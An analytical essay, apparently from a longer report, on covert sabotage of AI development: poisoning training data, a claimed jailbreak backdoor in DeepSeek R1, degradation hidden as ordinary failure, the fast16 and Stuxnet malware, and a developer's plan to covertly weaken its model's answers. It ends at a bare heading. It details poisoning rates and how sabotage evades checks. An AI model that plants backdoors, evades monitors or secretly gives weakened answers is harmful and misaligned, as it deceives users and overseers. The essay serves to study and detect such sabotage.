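Only 3.4 per cent of the sampled pages had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and filters for language and quality let through 5.5 per cent of the pages that remained. Overall, about 0.13 per cent of attempts would succeed. Getting 250 poisoned pages into a training set would therefore take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which software could automate. Commercial developers use their own filters, so the success rate against them may differ.

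General damage would take far more comments than anyone could post unnoticed. The planted comments averaged under 40 words, or about 50 tokens. At that length, poisoning 1 per cent of a ten-trillion-token training set would take about two billion surviving comments, which would require about 1.5 trillion attempts. Longer comments would reduce that number, but not by enough to escape notice.

Graf and colleagues also tested the effect of a small amount of surviving text by training models on comments that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. At the lowest dose, 0.001 per cent, the largest model trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly's experiment. It preferred the favoured brand 63.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After the models were trained as assistants on clean data, this gap shrank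 from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. Larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones, which is a disadvantage for a saboteur targeting a frontier developer.

Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf's tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of planted claims. Gibberish poison like Souly's might therefore not survive at a developer that rewrites its data, but a believable false statement often would.

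Poisoning aimed at particular tasks can also leave a model's overall scores nearly unchanged. *PoisonForge* (2026) compared 12 models before and after poisoning 1 per cent of their training examples. Across three standard benchmarks, scores changed by an average of one percentage point and never by more than 3.4. Scores improved slightly in 16 of the 36 comparisons. Sabotage that spoiled one valuable skill might be similarly hard to detect from overall scores, but these experiments planted specific behaviours and did not try to remove a skill.

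### Aiming data at one rival

Banerjee and Aarne call the poisoning of pre-training data by outsiders a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker can't control which text survives filtering or which developer uses it. The attacker can narrow the target somewhat by choosing a language with little online material. Poisoned text could then make up a noticeable share of what is available in that language, and would mostly affect developers who build models for its speakers.

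The examples used in later training are a better target for an attacker who can reach them. Developers keep most of them private, so the attacker usually needs an insider or a contractor, but poisoning them affects only one company. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check these examples less carefully than text from the web. They cite the Phantom Transfer experiment, in which an AI reviewer failed to filter out poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

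If a developer trains on the ratings that users give its chatbot, saboteurs can try to corrupt its models without an insider. A coordinated group of users can give bad answers high ratings, and only that developer's models will be trained on those ratings. The developer can limit the damage by giving less weight to ratings that come from new accounts or arrive in bursts.

### The DeepSeek R1 claim

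The best-known claim of data poisoning outside a laboratory concerns DeepSeek's R1, and the evidence for it is thin. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) reported that R1 dropped its safeguards, without searching the web, when a request mentioned Pliny's work. They concluded that DeepSeek had trained on Pliny's public code repository, which contained jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) for more than 25 models. The delay also matched a prediction, made in July 2024 by an acquaintance of Figueroa's, that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models.

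The conclusion is possible, since developers do collect public code and Pliny was well known. But the post relies on the model's behavior to infer what was in the training data. It includes no sample of DeepSeek's data and no comparison with a similar model that had never seen the repository. It presents Figueroa's own social media post as confirmation, and Pliny, as the repository's owner, had an interest in the result.

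Another, simpler explanation is that R1 was easy to jailbreak by many methods. Cisco reported in January 2025 that it failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. The model could also have learned who Pliny was from news stories and social media without ever seeing the repository. Repeating the request with an invented name would have been an easy test. If R1 had dropped its safeguards for a fictional jailbreaker too, that would have suggested the repository had little effect.

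Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless state as fact that Pliny backdoored R1, citing only this post. The claim is best treated as unconfirmed. Even if it is true, the backdoor is a case of subversion, not lost capability.

### Harm to the saboteur's own side

Competing AI developers rely on many of the same inputs. American and Chinese companies both use PyTorch and train on text from the public web. A saboteur that corrupts PyTorch or public web text may damage its own models as well as its rival's.

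This has happened to states before. According to the American and British governments, Russian military hackers put destructive malware called NotPetya into an update for Ukrainian accounting software in 2017. The malware spread far beyond Ukraine and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. Its victims included the Danish shipping company Maersk and Russia's own state oil company, Rosneft.

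A state that plants a flaw in a shared library can protect its own developers by giving them a corrected version. But it has to give the correction to all of them, and any engineer who receives it without an explanation may ask what it is for, or compare it with the public version and work out what the state has done. If the state gives it to only the one or two most important companies, the rest of its industry, its universities and its allies stay exposed.

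Poisoned text is easier for its author to filter out, at least at first, because the author knows what it looks like. Filtering gets harder once other people quote, translate or rewrite the text. The rewriting that Graf's team tested would change the wording a filter searches for while often preserving the false claim. Companies also train on the outputs of one another's models, so a fault planted in a rival's model could come back in text that model writes. The author can't withdraw any of this material, and may not learn for months whether the rival used it.

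The risk of damaging their own side restrains some attackers more than others. A country with several leading developers has more to lose from a corrupted software library or polluted web data than a country that is far behind or has built its own chips and software. Attackers who fear such damage will prefer narrower targets, such as one customer's firmware or one contractor's training examples. Attacks on these targets require more access and leave fewer possible suspects.

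## Degradation that looks like ordinary failure

Hidden degradation is a loss of speed, quality or reliability small enough to pass for ordinary failure. A saboteur who can reach one developer's firmware or training examples has to choose how much damage to do. Engineers will investigate a training run that collapses, but they may tolerate one that is a little slow or produces a slightly weaker model, because these problems often occur without sabotage.

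### What "undetectable" means

Whether a developer detects a loss in performance depends on the test it runs, the baseline it compares the result with, and its budget for checking.

If a developer's accelerators run 5 per cent slow, an accuracy test would miss the problem because every answer is still right. A speed test would catch it only if the engineers know how fast the chips should be. If someone slowed the chips before delivery, the developer's own records would show the same speed from the first day, so the engineers would need an outside baseline, such as the data sheet or another customer's results. Budget limits detection most when faults appear late in a run. Repeating a 90-day run on different machines would expose many of these faults, but would cost as much as the original.

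A claim that sabotage would go undetected therefore means little unless it specifies all three. This applies to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 deterrence proposal that assumes states can quietly degrade one another's training.

### Four kinds of loss

| What gets worse | What the developer sees | Ordinary explanation | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The run finishes late | Heat, a congested network, badly tuned software | Compare with identical chips elsewhere |
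| Quality | The model scores lower than planned | Weak data, unlucky settings | Compare the loss with a forecast from smaller runs |
| Reliability | More crashes and restarts | A bad batch of chips | Compare failure rates across machines and suppliers |
| Research conclusions | An experiment favours the wrong method | The idea didn't work | Repeat the experiment on independent machines |

Slow or unreliable machines delay work, and a developer can measure the delay. Lost quality is harder to measure because nobody knows exactly how good the model should have been. A wrong research conclusion may do the most damage. If tampering makes a good training method look useless in a small experiment, the developer may abandon the method for all later models, even though no run was slow or broken.

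### How much delay a slowdown causes

Throughput is the amount of training data a run processes per day. If a run should take D days and sabotage removes a fraction f of its throughput, it takes D / (1 − f) days. For a 90-day run that loses 5 per cent:

90 / 0.95 = 94.7

The run finishes about 4.7 days late. A 1 per cent loss of throughput would delay it by 0.9 days, and a 10 per cent loss by 10 days. To delay the run by three weeks, a saboteur would have to remove 19 per cent of its throughput, and engineers would be unlikely to attribute a loss that large to bad luck.

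Some variation in throughput is normal. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that throughput rose and fell by 1 to 2 per cent over the day because its chips slowed in the midday heat. A lasting loss of 1 per cent could easily go unnoticed within that variation. A loss of 5 per cent that began halfway through the run would probably show up on a chart, but one that began on the first day might not.

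A delay of 4.7 days is small for the industry, because the record for computing power at one site has recently grown by only about 1.5 per cent in that time. But at an illustrative $2 per accelerator-hour, 4.7 extra days on 100,000 accelerators cost about $23 million. If the slowdown affects all the developer's machines for a year, the developer loses as much computing power as it would if one of ten equal sites shut down for six months, but there is no outage to investigate.

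### fast16

The most detailed public example of covertly corrupted research comes from nuclear weapons research. In April 2026 SentinelLABS, the research team of the American security company SentinelOne, disclosed malware whose core components date from 2005. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes how the malware altered the results of engineering simulations, which calculate how a structure or material will behave under stress.

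The malware had two main parts, a carrier program and a driver. The carrier copied itself to other Windows computers on the same network, relying on weak administrator passwords. It also installed the driver, a low-level program that changed other software as the computer loaded it into memory. The driver used 101 rules to recognise and patch particular sequences of instructions. Most of the patches redirected the target program, but one inserted a block of arithmetic that rescaled the program's numbers. The simulation still ran to the end but produced a wrong result.

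An engineer who distrusts a result can repeat the calculation on a second computer. SentinelOne thinks fast16 spread across a site partly to defeat that check, because the second computer would also be infected and give the same wrong answer. Its carrier also would not install itself on a computer that had any of 18 security products. An engineer could still have caught the error by repeating the calculation on an uninfected computer elsewhere.

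The code stayed obscure for two decades. Its name became public in 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, someone uploaded a sample to the malware-scanning site VirusTotal that October, and a SentinelOne researcher found it in 2019. He and a colleague could not work out its purpose for years, until they tried using AI. Even in 2026, only one of VirusTotal's scanning engines flagged the carrier.

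SentinelOne first suggested three programs the malware might target: LS-DYNA, which models crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese building-design program; and MOHID, which models water systems. In May 2026, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed LS-DYNA and added AUTODYN, a similar program. It found that the malware interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and only once the simulated material reached densities that uranium reaches inside an implosion bomb. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis of the code, had already found that the tampering started only when a simulation was well under way. An engineer who tested an infected computer by simulating a car crash or doing a short trial run would have got correct results.

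### Did the engineers notice?

Accounts differ on how large the errors were. SentinelOne called them small but systematic. The Chinese security company Antiy wrote that they often lay beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit, which nobody would spot in a single calculation. Symantec examined the patches more closely a few weeks later and found much larger changes. At full strength, several cut a value to a tenth of its true size or less. Symantec's figures deserve more weight because they come from the code that did the tampering and from a test of its effect.

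The reductions mostly grew as the simulated uranium became denser, so a graph might not have looked strange. The physicist David Albright told Zero Day that engineers would probably have seen nothing unusual in values 1 to 5 per cent too low. Symantec is less sure, because changing one output without changing the quantities that depend on it leaves inconsistencies that an expert might spot.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the engineers noticed a problem. The malware could handle up to ten builds of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers had blamed the software and gone back to an earlier release, and that the attackers then adapted the malware to it. If so, fast16 concealed the sabotage, but the engineers still noticed its effects.

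Zero Day reports that the false data made successful simulated detonations look like failures. Symantec has not established which way the results misled the engineers, but expects delay and disruption in either case. No victim has publicly come forward, and nobody has shown that fast16 delayed any weapons programme.

### Who made it

The leaked NSA file that mentioned fast16 listed other malware the agency's hackers might find on a target's computer, with instructions on how to react. Its entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on", which suggests that the NSA knew of the malware and regarded it as friendly. The effort required, and the knowledge of both bomb physics and the target's software, also suggest that a state built it. Zero Day concludes that the United States, Israel or another ally probably did. That inference is reasonable, but no government has admitted creating fast16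 and no public document names its author.

The evidence for Iran as the target is also circumstantial. Albright points to the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium. Academic publications show that Iranians used both simulation programs in that period. Albright can't exclude North Korea or possibly Syria.

Antiy's *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* accepts SentinelOne's technical findings, but states as fact that the US government was behind fast16 and criticises SentinelOne for only hinting at this. It also argues that SentinelOne released the report in April 2026, when a new war with Iran seemed possible, to frighten America's adversaries by showing off an older and stealthier weapon than Stuxnet. As evidence of motive, it cites SentinelOne's government contracts and its executives' official connections.

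Antiy's case against the United States relies on the same leaked file and the same general signs of a state author, so it doesn't strengthen the attribution. Its accusation of psychological warfare is even weaker, because contracts and timing don't show that anyone in government asked for the report. (Antiy acknowledges its own political stance.) But Antiy is right that the fast16 and Stuxnet operations overlapped. SentinelOne said that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, but Stuxnet's developers were already preparing in 2005, as Zero Day also points out.

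### Stuxnet

Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz, while operators' screens showed them working normally. An early version worked the valves on the centrifuges to raise the pressure inside them, according to Zetter in *Countdown to Zero Day*, and a later one changed their speed. By contrast, fast16 may have shown a failure on screen when the simulated bomb had worked well.

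Stuxnet did its damage gradually and went undetected for about three years, although Antiy, contrasting it with fast16, describes its destruction as quick and visible. The damage was hard to notice because centrifuges at Natanz often broke anyway. Zetter reported in *How Digital Detectives Deciphered Stuxnet* (WIRED, 2011) that Iran normally replaced up to 10 per cent of them a year, so with about 8,700 installed, some 800 replacements would have been unremarkable. Later estimates put the actual number at between 1,000 and 2,000 in a few months. International inspectors saw the excess when they reviewed camera footage, but they could not determine the cause from it.

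Stuxnet came to light in 2010 because it spread beyond Natanz and crashed other computers. According to Zero Day, its exposure gave Iranian engineers reason to suspect sabotage behind every glitch. Engineers who investigate ordinary faults as possible attacks have less time for enrichment, so Stuxnet could still slow the program after it was discovered.

### The ByteDance intern

The closest known case in AI involves an insider. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024. In October it said he had maliciously interfered with model training that summer, as TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) reports. According to an internal memo described in The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), he manipulated code and made unauthorised changes to disrupt his team's training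 tasks.

ByteDance said the intern was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, according to Chen (2024) in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*. An unnamed source in the same account said he had repeatedly denied wrongdoing. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. It also asked for a public apology and 20,000 yuan in expenses, according to Xu (2024) in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*. A court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted the case in November 2024, and no judgment seems to have been made public since.

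The scale of the damage is disputed. Social media posts claimed that the interference affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost $10 million or more. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that ByteDance called such figures "seriously exaggerated" and said its large models and commercial projects had not suffered. The 8 million yuan ByteDance sought in its lawsuit would pay for about 550,000 processor-hours at $2 each, enough to run 8,000 processors for three days or 500 for six and a half weeks. ByteDance had reason to play down the damage in public but little reason to claim less in court than it thought it could prove, so the true loss was probably closer to the lawsuit's figure than to the rumoured one.

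One post alleged that the intern sat through meetings about the faults while "pretending to be clueless". Nobody has confirmed this, but any insider in such meetings could learn what colleagues suspect and which checks they plan to run. The accused was also a capable researcher. He was first author of a paper on image generation that won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that December, according to Yicai Global's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award*. Colleagues may not think to question code changes by someone that good, though the award has no bearing on whether he did it.

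### Why large training runs offer cover

Machines often break during large training runs. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 accelerators, or roughly one every three hours, so an extra crash caused by sabotage would not have stood out. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

Crashing a run is still an inefficient way to slow it down secretly. Meta's machines spent more than 90 per cent of the period training, so interruptions took up less than 2.4 hours a day in total, or at most about 19 minutes each. A saboteur who wanted to waste 5 per cent of each day (72 minutes) would have to cause about four more crashes a day. That would raise the failure rate by half and prompt engineers to investigate.

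Silent data corruption offers better cover. A chip with this fault returns a wrong result without an error message, so the run carries on. Meta attributed six of its 419 interruptions to it, or one every nine days. Google, in *Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models* (2023), expected such faults to affect training every week or two. Both figures probably understate the problem, since they can include only faults that engineers recognise. A study of more than a million ordinary processors at Alibaba, *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023), found that 3.61 in every 10,000 produced silent errors. AI accelerators may not have the same rate, but if they did, a site with 100,000 of them would have about 36 faulty ones.

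The effect of these errors on a model is less clear. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma et al., 2025) compared training on faulty machines with training on healthy ones. The errors were usually small, but the models could still end up with different weights, and sometimes the loss jumped. A developer that finds one corrupting chip therefore can't easily tell how much worse it made the model. It also can't easily tell whether the chip failed by itself or was sabotaged.

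Loss spikes also occur without an obvious cause. Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) saw about 20 while training PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time. After each one, they reloaded a checkpoint from shortly before the spike and skipped a few hundred batches of data. When they trained on the same data from a different checkpoint, the spike did not return, so bad data alone could not explain it. Sabotage that causes spikes is now harder to pass off as ordinary failure. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, involved no unrecoverable spikes and no returns to an earlier checkpoint.

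### What limits the cover

If engineers set up the training software so that the same inputs always produce exactly the same outputs, they can load an old checkpoint, repeat a few hundred steps on other machines and compare the numbers. Google used such replays to find chips that silently corrupted Gemini's training. Because the method only detects differences between machines, it misses a fault that they all share, which is the kind fast16 was designed to create. Some of the replays therefore need hardware and software from a separate source.

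Scaling predictions give a baseline for quality. Engineers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the full-sized run. OpenAI, in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), said it had accurately predicted the final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth as much computing. A simple version of the curve is

L = a × C⁻ᵇ

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computing, and a and b are constants. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured b at about 0.05. With that value, a run that loses 5 per cent of its useful computing but still finishes on schedule ends with a loss only 0.26 per cent too high. If the loss is 1 per cent too high, the run has wasted the equivalent of 18 per cent of its computing. Later curves use other constants, but small errors in the loss still correspond to large amounts of computing.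 A forecast accurate to 1 per cent would therefore expose a badly damaged run and miss a slightly damaged one. (Statistical tests can pick out smaller effects if the developer has enough comparable runs.)

Twenty repeat runs at a thousandth of the full scale take only 2 per cent of the main run's computing, and they can show whether two data centres given the same code and data produce equally good models. But some faults appear only at full scale. PaLM's largest model, for example, had loss spikes during training that its smaller models did not.

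These checks work best on the final training run, where engineers have a forecast, months of records and a lot of money at stake. They work less well on new research, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. The engineers whom fast16 targeted had the same problem, because they were running simulations to learn whether their design would work. Developers are also likely to repeat a successful experiment before building on it, but they may abandon an idea after one failure. Rerunning a random sample of failed experiments on independent machines would give developers some protection and cost much less than repeating a 90-day run.

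## Companies that weaken the service they sell to rivals

A company that sells access to its AI model usually runs the model on its own servers, so it can give one customer worse answers than another without touching the customer's machines. Some customers are competitors, because AI developers use one another's models to write code and test ideas. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would weaken its newest model for certain work on frontier AI without telling the people affected, but it dropped the secrecy within two days.

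### What Anthropic planned

Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June with new classifiers, separate AI systems that look for restricted subjects in customers' requests. Requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice.

Anthropic instead planned for Fable to give weaker answers to requests about frontier model development, such as building the software that trains a large model or designing an accelerator. Anthropic explained this in the model's system card, a 319-page document on its tests and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, which states that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and names three techniques. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors are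 lists of numbers that the operator adds to the model's internal calculations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, which the operator can apply to only some requests.

All three leave Fable running, so a customer who checked which model had answered would have found nothing wrong. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, which an attentive customer might have noticed.

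Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The effect is negligible for a typical customer but may not be for an affected one. If every organisation sent the same number of requests, those affected would have received weakened responses to about 30 per cent of them (0.03 / 0.1). The real share was probably lower, because organisations that build models tend to be heavy users.

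### The charge of secret sabotage

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) also quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for biology, and concluded that the measure had more to do with market position than safety.

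Anthropic said it limited this work because it worried about speeding up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected. It later told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it also didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips.

Neither reason explains the secrecy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's practical argument for it. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests, so it could release the model sooner.

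The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, agrees that a visible downgrade shows users which wording the classifier catches, so they can keep rewording a request until it gets through. But thezvi rejects hidden downgrades because once customers know about them, every odd answer about machine learning looks suspicious. A measure that affects 0.03 per cent of requests could therefore make people distrust 3 per cent of them. This objection seems right, and Anthropic's estimate of affected traffic did not account for the added distrust.

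On 10 June Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It kept the restriction and warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests. Two days later it suspended Fable altogether to comply with US export controls, and restored access on 1 July, according to a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced. The hidden version could only have been in use for a few days.

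### Whether Anthropic disclosed the policy

Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that researchers noticed Fable's odd behaviour and that the model's documentation didn't disclose the restriction. The second claim is wrong. Interconnects quoted the passage disclosing it on launch day, Willison quoted it a day later, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* places it on page 13 of the model's card. The card's changelog shows that Anthropic replaced the passage on 11 June, so the current version describes only the visible fallback.

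Engadget's first claim is doubtful too. Goldman and Understanding AI both trace the outcry to the paragraph in the card, and Engadget describes no test that could have revealed the weakening.

The disclosure was easy to miss, though. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said Opus 4.8 would answer queries on some topics and promised to tell users when this happened. Its developer guide, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers to prepare for classifiers that decline requests. A customer who relied on those passages would have expected a notice every time.

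Engadget and Quiroz-Gutierrez, whose account is cited earlier for this case, also wrote that the first version quietly passed requests to a weaker model. This is mistaken, because the original card ruled out any switch to another model, and the switch to Opus 4.8 came later as the remedy.

### A public policy with hidden acts

An individual act can be covert even if the policy behind it is published, just as a disclosed kill switch can slow a chip without notice. The Fable policy was deliberate, and on launch day it also met the condition of concealment, because Anthropic said publicly that it would weaken some answers but didn't tell customers which ones.

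The other three of the five conditions for covert sabotage are harder to judge. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers, which is different from slowing them down. A refusal leaves a rival no worse off than if Claude didn't exist, but a rival that mistakes a poor answer for Fable's best effort may lose time by building on it or abandoning a good idea. The hidden version could do this harm even if Anthropic only meant to withhold help.

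The main obstacle to calling the policy sabotage is showing that it misled a rival who was entitled to good answers. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models, so a rival that did so had little right to them. An academic doing permitted research was entitled to an honest attempt or an honest refusal, but wasn't a rival. The policy would have met all five conditions only if it misled a competitor whose work the terms allowed, in order to hold that competitor back. A company that trains its own models and asked Fable about chip design might have been such a competitor, but no such customer has come forward.

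### Distillation

Distillation gives AI companies another motive to weaken the service they sell. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor that distills a company's model avoids much of the research that produced it.

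In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording of politically sensitive answers |

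DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for about 1 per cent of the total. Copying on this scale is cheap. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens at $25 per million tokens, all 16 million exchanges would cost about $400,000. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so few may have stood out individually.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, shared infrastructure and request metadata, which in some cases matched particular staff. It also said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic published no logs to support these claims, and its post contains no reply from any of the three companies. Interconnects calls the evidence too opaque to be fully believable. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, since it used the episode to argue for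 export controls it already supported.

Even if the accusation is true, distillation, like theft, isn't sabotage.

### Refusing copiers or misleading them

A company that suspects a customer of copying its model can close the account, or keep it open and supply answers that make poor training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) showed one way to supply such answers. The method changes how a model picks its words so that its answers still make sense to readers but are less useful for training another model. It also makes the model somewhat less accurate.

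The case for misleading copiers is that closing their accounts doesn't stop them. Anthropic describes resellers that replace each banned account with a new one, including one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. A copier who doesn't know the answers are bad has no reason to open a new account and may waste months training on them.

The main argument against giving suspected copiers bad answers is that innocent customers will get them too. Suppose that one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of copiers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Out of a million accounts, it flags 950 copiers and 9,990 innocent customers, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts are innocent. These customers could appeal if the company closed their accounts, but they can't appeal against bad answers they don't know they're getting. The resellers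 make such mistakes more likely because they mix copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Misleading a proven copier who used a fraudulent account probably isn't covert sabotage, because the copier had no right to the service, but misleading a competitor who is an honest customer could be. Openly refusing service is better because it avoids that risk, even though it lets some copiers through. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for copying without harming legitimate customers, but it didn't say whether these would alter answers. When it launched Fable, it planned to notify suspected distillers but not people building frontier models. That difference is hard to justify, because its terms forbid both activities.

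### Announced cut-offs

OpenAI was open about its plan to withdraw its models from Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several developers. After SpaceX, whose AI business competes with OpenAI, bought Cursor, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access. It proposed 12 November as the date, which gave Cursor 76 days to prepare.

Anthropic has given less warning. In June 2025, according to Windsurf's chief executive, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. Windsurf is another coding tool, and OpenAI was reportedly going to buy it. That August, Anthropic also cut off OpenAI, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken Anthropic's terms.

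Openly cutting off a rival's access may do more damage than secretly weakening the service slightly, and the motive may be the same. But the rival knows about the cut-off and can adapt, as it could to an export control. A short deadline makes adapting harder, but the cut-off is still not covert.

### Two older software cases

Software companies faced similar accusations long before they sold language models. In the early 1990s, Microsoft's Windows ran on top of a simpler operating system, usually Microsoft's own MS-DOS. Digital Research sold a competing system, DR DOS. A test version of Windows 3.1 contained code that checked which of the two was present. If it found DR DOS, it displayed a vague, numbered error message telling the user to contact support, even though Windows could keep running.

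Microsoft had encrypted the code, known as the AARD code after initials that appear in it, and designed it to resist inspection. The programmer Andrew Schulman published an analysis of it in 1993. Microsoft disabled the check in the finished product but left the code there. The company said it wanted to warn users about an untested combination. Internal emails released in a later lawsuit undermine that defence, since one executive wrote that users should feel uncomfortable, suspect DR DOS when they met bugs, and buy MS-DOS. Caldera, which had acquired DR DOS, sued in 1996, and Microsoft settled in 2000 for what was later revealed to be $280 million. Microsoft made a competitor's product look faulty and hid the reason, which is covert sabotage, though the target wasn't an AI programme.

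Intel's case is closer to Fable's. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor. Intel's compiler produced versions of the same routine that ran at very different speeds, and the finished program chose between them when it ran. For some routines, the program checked whether Intel had made the processor. A chip from Intel's competitor AMD could therefore get a slow version even when it could run a fast one, and the programmer and the user would probably blame AMD for the slowdown.

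Intel had no general duty to tune its compiler for a competitor's chips, but its customers didn't know that the compiler checked who made a processor as well as what the processor could do. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Intel in 2009, and Intel settled in 2010 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement required Intel to tell customers that the compiler might favour Intel processors, and to set aside $10 million for those who wanted to rebuild their software with another compiler. As with Fable, the remedy was mainly disclosure.

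### Testing a service from outside

Programmers could find the AARD and Intel checks because the software was on their own computers. A customer of an online model sees only its answers, and these vary even when nothing has changed, because the model picks each word partly at random. The customer therefore has to compare many answers from the service with many from a trusted copy of the model, called the reference.

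Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are answers from the reference, y and y′ are answers from the service, and k measures how similar two answers are. If both sets come from the same model, answers resemble each other as much across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. The tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times, recalculating each time, to find out how large a result could arise by chance.

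"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" compared 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models against the weights Meta had published, and found that 11 gave measurably different answers. These differences don't prove sabotage, because a service can also change a model's answers by storing its weights less precisely to save money, or by setting it up differently.

The test needs a reference, and for a closed model like Fable only the developer has one. A customer can compare new answers with saved ones instead, but any difference could come from an ordinary update or a mistake. In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. In the worst hour, one of them sent 16 per cent of requests for one model to the wrong servers. Anthropic took weeks to resolve the bugs, even with full access to its systems.

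It is also hard to detect a change that affects only some requests. Suppose that a customer scores answers as right or wrong. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from a success rate p to a lower rate q, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the customer needs roughly this many answers from each source:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

If the weakening cuts success from 80 to 50 per cent on requests about training infrastructure, 36 such requests are enough to detect it. But if it affects only 0.03 per cent of a random mix of requests, the average success rate falls by 0.009 percentage points, and the customer would need about 310 million requests. So the customer has to guess which subject the company has targeted.

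If a company weakens its service only for particular customers, an AI developer can look for this by sending identical requests from its own account and from one that the seller can't connect to it, then comparing the results. The technology site Ars Technica ran a similar test in 2008, when it changed the maker's name that a processor from VIA, a small competitor of Intel, reported to software. When the processor reported Intel's name, its score on one memory test rose by 47 per cent, although the hardware was the same. The test didn't establish that Intel's compiler was the cause.

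That method would probably have missed the Fable safeguards, because they reacted to the subject of a request and would have weakened both accounts' answers equally. The customer would instead have to compare tasks of equal difficulty on restricted and unrestricted subjects, but nobody can be sure two different tasks are equally hard.

### The law

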